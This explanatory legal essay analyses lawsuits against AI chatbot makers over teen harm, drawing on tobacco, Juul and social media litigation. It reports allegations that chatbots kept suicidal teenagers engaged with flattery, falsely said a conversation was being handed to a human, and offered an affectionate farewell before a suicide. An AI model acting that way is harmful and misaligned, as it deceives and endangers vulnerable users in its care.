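FIRE, a free-speech organization, wanted an appeals court to take up the question immediately. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that delay would magnify the chilling effect on expression. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* also describes Conway's First Amendment analysis as "cursory." The criticism has some force. A student who asks a chatbot to explain the French Revolution receives ideas, and if the right belongs to the reader, it is not obvious why it should depend on whether a human chose each word.

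Precedent also helps the developers. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts that Character.AI cited cases in which courts dismissed negligence and product-liability claims over harmful media before discovery, including claims that speech had led a minor to suicide. A family cannot avoid those precedents merely by describing a chatbot's speech as product design.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway classed the chatbot's human mannerisms, such as stuttering and "Uhm", as design. But these mannerisms are text on a screen, so a court that ordered the company to remove them would be telling it to write different words. The same objection applies to a claim that ChatGPT is too warm or too agreeable.

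The First Amendment defense is much weaker against claims about age checks, parental alerts or time limits, which a judge can assess without judging the content of any message. Families can also distinguish their claims from the older cases about films and songs, because those works address everyone in the same way, while a chatbot responds to one child and may have a record of earlier conversations with her. A widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State shooting has argued that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

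### How does a family show a design defect?

Suppose the girl in the earlier hypothetical tells the chatbot that she wants to die, and it keeps talking with her for two hours in its usual sympathetic tone. Her parents propose an alternative design that recognizes the crisis, ends the ordinary conversation and refers her to a crisis line.

Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the dangers of the design with its benefits. California's version comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) and allows the jury to consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for users. Once the family shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

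To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose teenagers have 50 million conversations with the chatbot each year, 100,000 of which involve a real crisis, and the present design contributes to 40 serious injuries. If the alternative detects 90% of crises and prevents half of the injuries in those it detects, it prevents 40 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 18 injuries a year.

The alternative costs $9 million a year, or $500,000 for each injury prevented. It also interrupts one in a thousand harmless conversations, such as a student's questions about *Romeo and Juliet*. That is about 50,000 interruptions, or roughly 2,800 per injury prevented. Most jurors would probably accept that tradeoff.

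The company's best reply is that ending the conversation could itself be dangerous. A girl who has told nobody else may feel rejected when the chatbot cuts her off. If the new design caused 18 injuries of its own, it would be no safer than the old one. The parents might therefore do better to propose a chatbot that keeps responding but drops the flattery, withholds dangerous information and connects her to a person. With either design, the case would depend heavily on experiments, and the company probably has the best data.

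Adam Raine's parents allege in their suit that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This is useful evidence that OpenAI could have blocked those conversations, although the two tasks differ. A request for a song's lyrics is usually obvious from one message, whereas a crisis may emerge over weeks.

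McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT kept him engaged and falsely indicated that it was handing the conversation to a human. This allegation needs less technical proof because OpenAI could have provided the handoff or stopped ChatGPT from saying one was happening.

Families can also argue that the product was less safe than ordinary users expect. The Raines make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A jury can apply this test without doing calculations, but a developer may answer that the technology is too new for the public to have settled expectations.

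### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Causation is especially hard to prove after a suicide because common law has traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a deliberate choice that breaks the causal link between someone else's carelessness and the death. Courts make exceptions, such as when a hospital has custody of the patient.

Garcia conceded that Character.AI never had physical custody of her son. She argued that its control over the app created a similar duty, but Conway found no authority for that. Conway relied instead on a general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. According to the complaint, the defendants knew of the risks before they released the app.

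This reasoning also helps later families argue causation, because a foreseeable act is less likely to break the chain of causation. Garcia would still have had to persuade a jury that Sewell would have lived if the company had taken those precautions.

A defendant will usually argue that the child's mental illness caused the harm. In *Garcia*, a therapist had diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media without knowing about Character.AI. The timing supported his mother's case, since his decline and diagnosis came after he started using the app. When the illness came first, a family can still recover damages, because tort law protects vulnerable people as well as healthy ones. But the family must prove that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot.

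Chat logs make that easier than it was in the older media cases, where nobody could know what a song had meant to a particular listener. Shamblin's logs, for example, include an affectionate farewell from ChatGPT after he indicated it was time to end his life. Logs can also help the defence. In the Raine case, OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to seek help.

Shamblin's family also invokes the law against aiding a suicide, McGuireWoods notes. If a court accepted that a chatbot could aid a suicide in the legal sense, the company could hardly argue that the suicide was an unrelated intervening act. But such laws normally require intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count.

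OpenAI's argument that Adam broke its terms of use is a version of the misuse defence. Misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the seller could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI bans the use of ChatGPT for self-harm and has built safeguards against it, so it foresaw such use. In many states, a jury could still reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault, but it would judge a teenager against other teenagers, not adults.

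Failure-to-warn claims can also fail on causation. In Florida, a plaintiff who never read a product's warning cannot blame the injury on what the warning left out. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known about the danger. Conway accepted this and did not require her to show a history of heeding warnings.

The defence is stronger when the user harms someone else. In a suit over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company also argued that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. A plaintiff would have to show that the conversations themselves revealed the danger.

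### Can the terms of use keep a child out of court?

A child can void a contract, but a clause in it may still send the dispute to private arbitration, which usually has no jury or public record. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an arbitrator had to decide whether a child's age voided her agreement with Snapchat's owner. The court reasoned that a minor's contract exists until the minor cancels it.

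Garcia disaffirmed any contract that Sewell had made with Character.AI. This mattered to her unjust enrichment claim, which alleged that the defendants had unfairly kept his subscription fees and personal data. A plaintiff cannot normally bring that claim if a contract covers the same subject. Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia disputed that any contract existed, and declined to assume that access to the app was adequate compensation for a child's data. She did not rule on arbitration.

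In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not bind a government agency suing in its own name. By the same reasoning, the arbitration clause in ChatGPT's terms should not bind a state attorney general who never accepted them.

### Can executives be personally liable?

A plaintiff can usually hold an executive liable for a company's wrongs by proving that he took part in the wrongful conduct or directed it, but not merely by showing that he runs the company. The plaintiff can also try to "pierce the corporate veil", which requires proof that the executive dominated the company so completely that it had no real independence, and that he used it for an improper purpose.

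Garcia used the second theory to bring Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, before a Florida court. She alleged that they had personally coded much of the model, formed the company to get around Google's safety rules, and left behind a "shell" when they returned to Google. Judge Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over them. This was a limited victory, because the founders had not submitted evidence to rebut the theory.

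In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the Florida Attorney General bases the case against Sam Altman on the allegation that he "actively and personally participated" in creating, directing or approving the deceptive conduct. The state also quotes him promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". His own statement ties him to the marketing more directly than his job title does, although he can call it puffery, meaning vague boasting that no reasonable customer takes literally.

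Florida must also show that its courts have jurisdiction over Altman, a Californian. In deciding this, Florida courts generally disregard what an out-of-state executive did in their home state on the company's behalf, except for fraud and other intentional misconduct. The Raines avoid this problem because they sued Altman in California.

Conway let a claim against Google for aiding and abetting proceed after ruling that the allegations could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. Google had allegedly refused in 2021 to release LaMDA, a chatbot model that Character.AI's founders built there, and its employees had warned that users might read too much into such a model's text. Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that at this stage the court could not consider what Google had done since 2021 to correct the problems. Companies might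 also write down fewer warnings if plaintiffs can use them this way. But a company that stops looking for dangers still risks a negligence claim, because negligence also covers risks it should have known about.

### Which claims are strongest?

On the present law, the main claims rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. A state's claim that a company made a specific, false promise of safety.
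2. A family's negligence or design claim about age checks, parental alerts or similar features.
3. A failure-to-warn claim by a parent who can credibly say that a warning would have changed what the family did.
4. A design claim about the chatbot's tone or personality, which is the most exposed to the First Amendment.
5. A school district's public-nuisance claim. A California appeals court refused to revive four districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.
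6. A claim over a crime that an adult user committed against someone else.

The order could change with the facts. For example, a family with a damning chat log and an internal memo could have a better case than a state relying on a vague advertisement.

The state's deception claim comes first because it concerns what the company told the public, not what the chatbot told the child. Consumer-protection statutes commonly cover services as well as products, so the claim doesn't usually depend on whether the chatbot is a product. Section 230 gives the company little protection because it wrote its own advertisements, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. The state doesn't have to propose an alternative design, and often doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt.

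Garcia sued for deception as a private plaintiff, so she had to plead that the deception had harmed her son. She alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real people, which met that requirement. But she never alleged that he believed the "therapist" he talked to was licensed. A state with a suitable statute could challenge the "therapist" label even if no child had believed it.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies unfounded claims of safety as the main charge in the eight suits that states filed on October 14. The states also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. A rating is easier to test than a statement that safety is "core to our mission", which OpenAI can defend as an aspiration.

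The weakness of a deception claim is that the company can stop the deception without changing the product. If OpenAI stopped telling parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, it would address much of the claim, but the chatbot could keep talking to teenagers exactly as before.

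## What did the tobacco and vaping lawsuits achieve?

The tobacco lawsuits changed how companies marketed cigarettes but not the cigarettes themselves. In 1998, the main cigarette makers agreed to stop advertising to children and to pay the states more than $200 billion. Youth smoking still fell steeply, partly because the payments made cigarettes more expensive. Later lawsuits against Juul, an e-cigarette company, led to similar marketing restrictions, but youth vaping had already fallen a long way by then.

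### Why smokers lost and states won money

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in the 1950s, but *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2010) reports that the industry never paid an individual smoker's claim before the 1998 settlement. One reason was that the companies made every case as expensive as possible and never offered to settle (Rabin, 1992, *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation*). Few lawyers working for a share of the winnings could afford to keep going.

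The companies also had good legal defences. Frohlich's *Statutes Aiding States' Recovery of Medicaid Costs from Tobacco Companies* lists assumption of risk (the smoker knew the danger and accepted it), contributory negligence (the smoker was careless too) and preemption (federal law overrides state law). Congress had required health warnings on cigarette packs since 1965, which made it easier to argue that smokers knew the danger. In 1969, it barred the states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that smokers therefore could not sue over the lack of stronger warnings in later advertisements, though they could still sue over outright lies.

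In 1994, states began suing over the cost of treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because the plaintiffs were states, the companies could not blame them for choosing to smoke. *A Complex Achievement* describes this as a shift from smokers' personal responsibility to corporate responsibility. The states also hired private lawyers for a share of any money recovered, so they could litigate for years without paying legal fees along the way.

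Still, the states' legal position was weaker than the outcome suggests. Like individual smokers, they had to prove that the companies' wrongdoing had caused people to smoke, and no state ever won a verdict. A court had dismissed Iowa's case and Alabama had never filed one, yet both received a share of the money. Viscusi and Hersch also report Viscusi's estimate that smokers save the public about 32 cents a pack overall, because they die earlier and collect less in pensions and nursing care. Mississippi called that argument "utterly repugnant to a civilized society" before the companies had made it, and most jurors would probably have agreed.

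The companies settled mainly because they could not predict what juries would do. Both sides said in the agreement that they wanted to avoid the expense, delay and uncertainty of further litigation, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). Cigarette companies' share prices rose on news that a settlement was likely.

### Joe Camel

The tobacco case most like today's state suits against OpenAI came from a private citizen. In December 1991, Janet Mangini, a family lawyer in San Francisco, sued R.J. Reynolds over Joe Camel, the cartoon character in its Camel advertisements. She did not claim that the company had injured her. California's unfair-competition law then allowed anyone to seek an injunction on the public's behalf. Since voters changed the law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, so a similar case today would usually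 need a public prosecutor.

In *Mangini v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1994), the plaintiff alleged that Camel's share of teenage smokers had risen from 0.5% in 1988 to at least 25% in 1992, and its sales to them from $6 million to $476 million. R.J. Reynolds argued that federal law preempted her claim. The Supreme Court of California unanimously disagreed, reasoning that selling cigarettes to minors was illegal in the state and that the duty not to encourage illegal sales was separate from any duty "based on smoking and health".

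The ruling opened the company's files. *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents Produced in Mangini* (Coughlin and Janecek, 1998) describes several million pages of documents and more than 100 informal interviews. In 1974, the head of marketing told the parent company's board that people aged 14 to 24 "represent tomorrow's cigarette business". In a secret planning forecast from 1976, the company wrote that it needed a successful new brand among 14-to-18-year-olds. In the next year's version, the passage referred to people aged 18 to 25.

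Coughlin and Janecek were Mangini's lawyers and chose the documents that helped their case. The Los Angeles Times' *R.J. Reynolds Targeted Kids, Records Show* reports that the company continued to deny targeting minors and said critics had taken the papers out of context. But the age ranges are hard to explain away, and the change between the two forecasts suggests that someone at the company saw the problem.

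R.J. Reynolds settled Mangini's suit in September 1997, three months before trial. It had agreed to end the Joe Camel campaign, and it released its documents on youth marketing and paid $10 million to the California cities and counties that had joined the case. In the settlement, the company called the suit "an early, significant and unique driver" of the controversy that led it to drop the character. The company was also under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, which had closed an earlier investigation in 1994 but brought its own case over Joe Camel in 1997, and the industry was by then negotiating a national deal with the states.

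The precedent set in *Mangini* did not last. In 2001, the US Supreme Court held that federal law preempted Massachusetts's limits on cigarette advertising near schools, because concern about young people seeing advertisements was "intertwined" with concern about health. In 2007, the Supreme Court of California accepted in *In re Tobacco Cases II* that this decision had overruled its reasoning in *Mangini*, and a class of Californians who had smoked as minors lost their claim for the companies' profits. By then, the Joe Camel campaign had been over for ten years and the documents were public. A state that settles with an AI developer could likewise keep what it has won even if Congress or a higher court later rejects its legal theory.

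### The Minnesota documents

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota obtained far more documents from the industry than Mangini did. The companies gave the plaintiffs' lawyers over 33 million pages, according to *Filtered or Unfiltered Information* (1999). The judge ordered the companies to store the documents in two depositories, one in Minneapolis, with 26 million pages, and another in Guildford, England. The Guildford depository held British American Tobacco's papers, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

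Minnesota was the first state to take the tobacco industry to trial. It settled in May 1998, before the jury reached a verdict, for $6.6 billion and restrictions on marketing and lobbying. The companies also agreed to maintain a document depository in Minnesota at their own expense for ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*. Companies added papers from later cases, and the depository held 93 million pages in 28,455 boxes by the time it closed in 2021 (Carrier, 2021, *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco*).

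The term about documents may have mattered more than the money. Lawyers elsewhere no longer had to spend years forcing the companies to hand over the same papers, a process that had been the industry's best way of exhausting them. Norwood Wilner, who was suing Brown & Williamson in Florida, was one of the first to benefit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tobacco Foes Win a Vast Memo Arsenal* reports that he found a document he said would persuade a jury that the company had tried to hide what it knew about the risks of smoking.

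Smokers did start to win. In *Engle*, a Florida class action, a jury found in 1999 that tobacco companies had committed fraud and conspired to hide the effects of smoking. The Florida Supreme Court later reversed the $145 billion in punitive damages and broke up the class, but let each former member rely on the jury's main findings. About 8,000 people then sued individually, and plaintiffs won 71 of the first 105 trials, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*.

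The documents were only part of the reason. Viscusi and Hersch argue that the states' settlements made jurors think of tobacco damages in billions of dollars and gave plaintiffs' lawyers the funds to bring more cases. According to a partial count by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, those lawyers had earned at least $11 billion in fees from the states' suits by 2001.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

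On November 23, 1998, the remaining 46 states, the District of Columbia and several territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. Smaller companies could join the settlement later.

The usual figure for the payments is $206 billion over 25 years. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement* gives just over $204 billion for the basic payments through 2025. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had settled separately for $36.8 billion in total, which, added to the $206 billion, makes about $243 billion. Other accounts put the four earlier settlements at about $40 billion, probably because Minnesota's better terms entitled some of the others to more money. The payments have no end date, so the companies still owe them every year.

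Each company's annual settlement payment depends on its current cigarette sales, not its sales during the years it misled people. Viscusi and Hersch therefore treat the settlement as a cigarette tax of about 33 cents a pack, or 40 cents with the four earlier settlements included. No legislature voted for the tax, and smokers paid most of it through higher prices.

The full text, which R.J. Reynolds publishes on its website, contains these main limits on the companies' conduct:

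- They may not target anyone under 18 in advertising, promotion or marketing.
- They may not use cartoons, billboards, advertisements on public transport, branded merchandise or paid placement in films and video games.
- They may give out free samples only where no minors are present, and may sponsor only one event a year under a brand name.
- They may not lobby against certain state measures to reduce smoking by minors.
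- They may not conspire to suppress research on smoking and health, and must close the trade bodies that had spoken for the industry.

The four companies also had to post documents from the states' suits, and from new cases about smoking and health, on public websites until June 2010. They could withhold anything they still claimed was privileged, a trade secret or confidential business information. A similar exception would let an AI developer withhold a great deal, because its most important test results may also be commercially sensitive.

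Some of these terms went further than a state could have gone by itself. Massachusetts tried to fill gaps in the agreement with advertising rules that the Supreme Court struck down in 2001. The companies could not challenge the agreement itself on the same grounds, because they had waived any claim that it violated the state or federal constitutions.

In return, the cigarette makers that signed the agreement got protection against being undercut by those that had not. Their payments to the states fall if they lose market share compared with 1997 and a firm of economists finds that the agreement was a significant cause. The first two percentage points of loss do not count, and each further point, up to 16⅔, reduces the payments by 3%. If the signatories' share fell from 98% in 1997 to 91%, five points would count and the payments would fall by 15%. On an annual payment of $8 billion, the states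 would lose $1.2 billion.

A state could avoid its share of the reduction in payments by passing and enforcing a law that made companies outside the agreement pay a similar amount per pack. The other states then had to absorb that share. A state that did nothing could lose its entire payment for the year, so it had a very strong reason to pass the law.

Viscusi and Hersch object that the levy falls on new companies that never deceived anyone. They had also worried that it would protect the large firms from competition, but they found little change in market concentration between 1998 and 2005.

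The formula is relevant to OpenAI's complaint that suits against one company leave its competitors unconstrained. The states made competitors pay too, but this required new laws in each state and a product that officials could count by the pack.

### Prices, advertising and youth smoking

The tobacco companies raised wholesale prices by about 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed the settlement. In Minnesota, the average retail price rose by 76 cents in 1999, according to *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases*.

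Viscusi and Hersch cite estimates that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette sales by 4% to 7%. A pack cost roughly $2 in 1998, so an extra 40 cents, or 20%, would have reduced sales by about 8% to 14%. There is good evidence that young people respond to prices too. All nine studies of price and youth smoking rates in the review *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* found that higher prices or taxes reduced smoking in at least some of the young people studied.

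The decline in youth smoking was much larger than that. In the federal Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the share of high-school students who had smoked in the previous month fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003 and 3.8% in 2021. The settlement did not cause all of this decline. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* notes that other policies came into force around the same time, and that the settlement made some of them easier to pass. By 2008, twenty states had raised their own cigarette taxes by at least a dollar a pack. In Minnesota, later state and federal tax increases added $3.87 a pack, about five times the rise that followed the settlement.

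The settlement also paid for a national advertising campaign called "truth", which told teenagers how the industry had tried to manipulate them. In 2005, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. Truth Initiative's *The Master Settlement Agreement* credits it with $174 in savings for every dollar spent between 2014 and 2019. Truth Initiative runs the campaign, so that figure deserves more caution, but the campaign would be an excellent use of the money even if the return were much lower.

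The marketing rules clearly reduced the kinds of advertising they covered. Between 1998 and 2005, the industry's spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million to $10 million, and on magazines from $337 million to $45 million, in 2005 dollars. Over the same period, spending on promotional allowances and price discounts tripled to $10.6 billion. Viscusi and Hersch see this as a reasonable response to higher prices, and argue that discounts reach legal buyers. But teenagers often get cigarettes from legal buyers, and discounts undo some of the price rise that was keeping teenagers from smoking.

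Enforcement took further litigation. California sued R.J. Reynolds for continuing to advertise in magazines that many teenagers read. The company eventually paid $11.4 million in penalties and agreed not to advertise in magazines where teenagers made up 15% or more of the readers, according to California Healthline's *R.J. Reynolds Settles Advertising Lawsuit for $11.4M in Penalties*. The Master Settlement Agreement's general ban on targeting minors made the lawsuit possible, but the states needed a numerical threshold to apply the ban easily. The Master Settlement Agreement also placed no specific limits on internet or direct-mail advertising, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

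### Where the money went

The states could spend almost all their money as they liked. Of the $56 billion they allocated between 2000 and 2005, only 3.5% went to tobacco control. About 30% went to health programmes of all kinds, and 23% covered budget shortfalls. Kentucky gave half of its money to tobacco farmers.

Some states also sold bonds backed by the tobacco companies' future payments, which gave them $16 billion at once but made them more financially dependent on the industry. In 2003, an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion in a class action over "light" cigarettes. The company needed to post a $12 billion bond to appeal, and investors feared that it would miss its next payment to the states. The states' tobacco bonds lost 20% of their value, and California cancelled a planned sale. States that had sued the industry for harming their residents now had a financial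 reason to hope that other injured residents would lose. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.

A settlement that paid the states a share of ChatGPT's revenue would create the same conflict. A fixed sum, or money that the states must spend on a named purpose, would reduce it.

### The cigarette itself

The agreement did not require the companies to make cigarettes less addictive or less deadly. It sets no limits on nicotine, tar or additives, and it gives the companies no financial reason to reduce them, since they would pay the same charge per pack even for a completely safe cigarette. Between 1998 and 2005, the market share of the cigarettes with the least tar fell from 1.6% to 0.6%, though low-tar cigarettes are not necessarily safer.

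An earlier deal, which the states and the companies reached in June 1997, would have done more, but it needed an act of Congress. The resulting bill would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad power over how companies make and market tobacco products. It would also have fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30% within five years and 60% within ten. Because the fine depended on youth smoking rates, the companies could not have avoided it by moving their money from billboards to discounts.

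The tobacco companies wanted protection from class actions and punitive damages in return for settling. When Congress removed that protection from the bill and raised the payments, the companies withdrew their support and the bill failed. The attorneys general then negotiated what they could get without Congress. The FDA did not gain authority over tobacco until 2009.

A federal lawsuit dealt more directly with cigarette design. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades, including about how they designed cigarettes to deliver more nicotine. She ordered them to publish corrective statements admitting what they had done, but they did not have to change the design. After years of appeals, the first statements appeared on television and in major newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements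 Among US Adults*.

### Juul

Juul launched its e-cigarette in 2015. It was small, easy to hide and high in nicotine, and it came in flavours such as mango and mint. According to the Oklahoma Attorney General, state investigators concluded that Juul became the leading vaping company by deliberately running advertisements that appealed to young people.

North Carolina sued Juul in May 2019 and in June 2021 became the first state to settle, for $40 million. Arizona and Washington followed with smaller settlements. In September 2022, the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads $438.5 Million Multistate Agreement With JUUL Labs* (2022) announced a joint settlement with 34 states and territories. California, New York, four other states and the District of Columbia settled for $462 million in April 2023. Minnesota took Juul and the cigarette company Altria to trial that spring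 and settled for $60.5 million before a verdict.

Families, school districts and local governments brought thousands of federal cases against Juul, and a judge in California handled them together as multidistrict litigation. Juul settled them in December 2022. News organizations put the total at between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion.

Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, was a defendant because it had bought 35% of Juul for $12.8 billion in December 2018 and helped sell its products. In May 2023, midway through a trial in a case brought by San Francisco's school district, Altria agreed to pay $235 million. By then it had lost nearly all of its investment, about fifty times what it paid the plaintiffs, and had exchanged its stake for some intellectual property.

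The terms of Juul's 2022 settlement resemble those of the tobacco settlement. Juul may not market to young people, pay for product placement, advertise on public transport, fund education programmes or show anyone under 35 in its advertisements, according to Claims Journal's *Juul Reaches $439 Million Settlement Over Marketing to Children* (2022). CSP Daily News reports that Juul also accepted limits on where shops could display its products and how much they could sell to one customer, and checks on whether shops complied.

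The 2023 settlement added two useful terms. Juul had to put millions more documents into a public depository and contribute up to $5 million more to it. The restrictions also bind five former directors and executives, including the founders, Adam Bowen and James Monsees, and any business they control that sells nicotine products, according to the New York Attorney General (2023). They cannot escape the terms by starting another vaping company. A similar clause could be valuable in a settlement with an AI developer, because AI founders and researchers often change companies.

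The National Youth Tobacco Survey, which the federal government usually runs in the first half of the year, shows how late these settlements came.

| Year | High-school students who vaped in the past month | Events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7% | Juul becomes the leading brand |
| 2018 | 20.8% | FDA calls youth vaping an epidemic; Altria invests |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries; Juul withdraws mint and fruit flavours; federal minimum age rises to 21 |
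| 2020 | 19.6% | FDA acts against most flavoured cartridges; pandemic closes schools |
| 2021 | 11.3% | First state settlement |
| 2022 | 14.1% | Settlements with 34 states and territories and with private plaintiffs |
| 2023 | 10.0% | Remaining large state settlements; Altria settles |
| 2024 | 7.8% | |

The rate fell by almost eight points between the 2019 and 2020 surveys, before any state had settled. The pandemic explains little of this, because the 2020 survey stopped in March when schools closed. The more likely causes are the lung injuries, the higher minimum age, the FDA's action on flavours, and Juul's own decisions to stop advertising and withdraw its most popular flavours. These all came within a few months of each other, so nobody can separate their effects with confidence. The lawsuits were one of several reasons for Juul to make those decisions, and the pending cases may have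 influenced it more than the final settlement terms did.

The 2021 figure is less reliable because many students answered at home, where they had less privacy and fewer friends to vape with. The federal researchers warned against comparing it with earlier years. The vaping rate then fell from 14.1% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2024, after the largest settlements. But by then Juul was no longer the main brand among teenagers, so limits on its marketing cannot explain much of the decline.

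Many of those who kept vaping had switched to disposable e-cigarettes. The FDA's 2020 policy covered flavoured cartridges like Juul's but not flavoured disposables. The share of high-school vapers using disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. In 2019, 59% of high-school vapers named Juul as their usual brand. In 2024, about 13% of young vapers had used Juul in the past month, while 36% had used Elf Bar, a Chinese disposable brand. The Juul settlements have no equivalent of the tobacco formula, so they cost Elf Bar nothing.

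Juul survived the lawsuits, but it came close to bankruptcy in late 2022, when it also faced an FDA order to take its products off the market. Early investors rescued it, and it cut about a third of its staff. The states also gave it time to pay. New Jersey agreed to instalments through 2027, with an option to spread the last one over five more years, according to WRNJ Radio's *AG Platkin, 33 states announce $435M settlement with JUUL Labs*. The FDA suspended its order within weeks, and in July 2025 it authorized Juul's tobacco and menthol products, including the version with 5% nicotine.

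| | Cigarettes | Juul |
|---|---|---|
| Time to settlement | Four years from the first state suits; more than forty from the first smokers' suits | Two years from the first state suit to the first settlement; four to the last large ones |
| Documents | Over 33 million pages in Minnesota; company websites until 2010 | Millions of documents in a public depository |
| Conduct terms | No youth marketing, cartoons or billboards; limits on lobbying | No youth marketing; limits on shops; former executives also bound |
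| Money | About $243 billion over 25 years, with payments continuing | Over $1 billion to states; a reported $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion to private plaintiffs; $235 million from Altria |
| Measured effect | Higher prices and less youth smoking, though taxes and other policies contributed | Little that researchers can separate from other causes; much of the fall in youth vaping came first |
| Left untouched | Nicotine content and cigarette design | Existing nicotine strength; competing disposable brands |

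## How did plaintiffs win the social media cases?

Plaintiffs won by suing over how companies designed their apps and what they told the public about them, rather than over what users posted. In March 2026, juries in Santa Fe and Los Angeles found against Meta within two days of each other. In August, a New Mexico judge ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, and Meta settled with most of the states later that month.

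### Suing over features

Under Section 230, a girl who develops an eating disorder after months of seeing posts that praise thinness normally cannot sue Instagram for carrying them. But her lawyers can point to the company's own decisions to send her notifications at night, give her a feed that never ended (infinite scroll), start videos automatically (autoplay) and not check her age. In *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the New Mexico Department of Justice explains that the state deliberately sued Meta over the company's own conduct rather than as a publisher.

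Courts accepted this approach gradually. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a suit alleging that Snapchat's "Speed Filter" and the app's rewards together encouraged dangerous behaviour. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court let claims proceed over a ten-year-old girl who accidentally hanged herself after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. However, this reasoning also gives the company a better argument under the First Amendment.

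Nevada's highest court ruled against TikTok in 2025 over features meant to keep young people on the app. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously let that state's suit over Instagram go ahead (CP24, *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules*, 2026). In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, Goldman (2026) suspects the Massachusetts judges of working backwards from the result they wanted, because they reinterpreted Section 230, a 1996 statute, from scratch after more than a thousand decisions about it. A higher court could still agree with him.

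Features are also harder to separate from content than plaintiffs suggest, because the appeal of an endless feed depends partly on what other people post in it. For this reason, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of the multidistrict litigation, accepted only part of the plaintiffs' theory. She ruled that Section 230 barred some claims about features that involved publishing other people's posts, and called this "a fairly significant limitation".

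Meta appealed the part it had lost. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on August 10 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), without deciding whether Gonzalez Rogers was right. The court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so Meta had to wait for a final judgment before it could appeal. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that the ruling will encourage online services to remove users' speech whenever someone makes a weak legal threat.

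The ruling also affects AI developers, many of which are based in the Ninth Circuit. If a federal court in California rejects OpenAI's Section 230 defense, OpenAI will usually have to hand over documents and go through a trial before it can appeal that decision.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first bellwether trial in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She said she had become addicted to the apps and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as the defendants.

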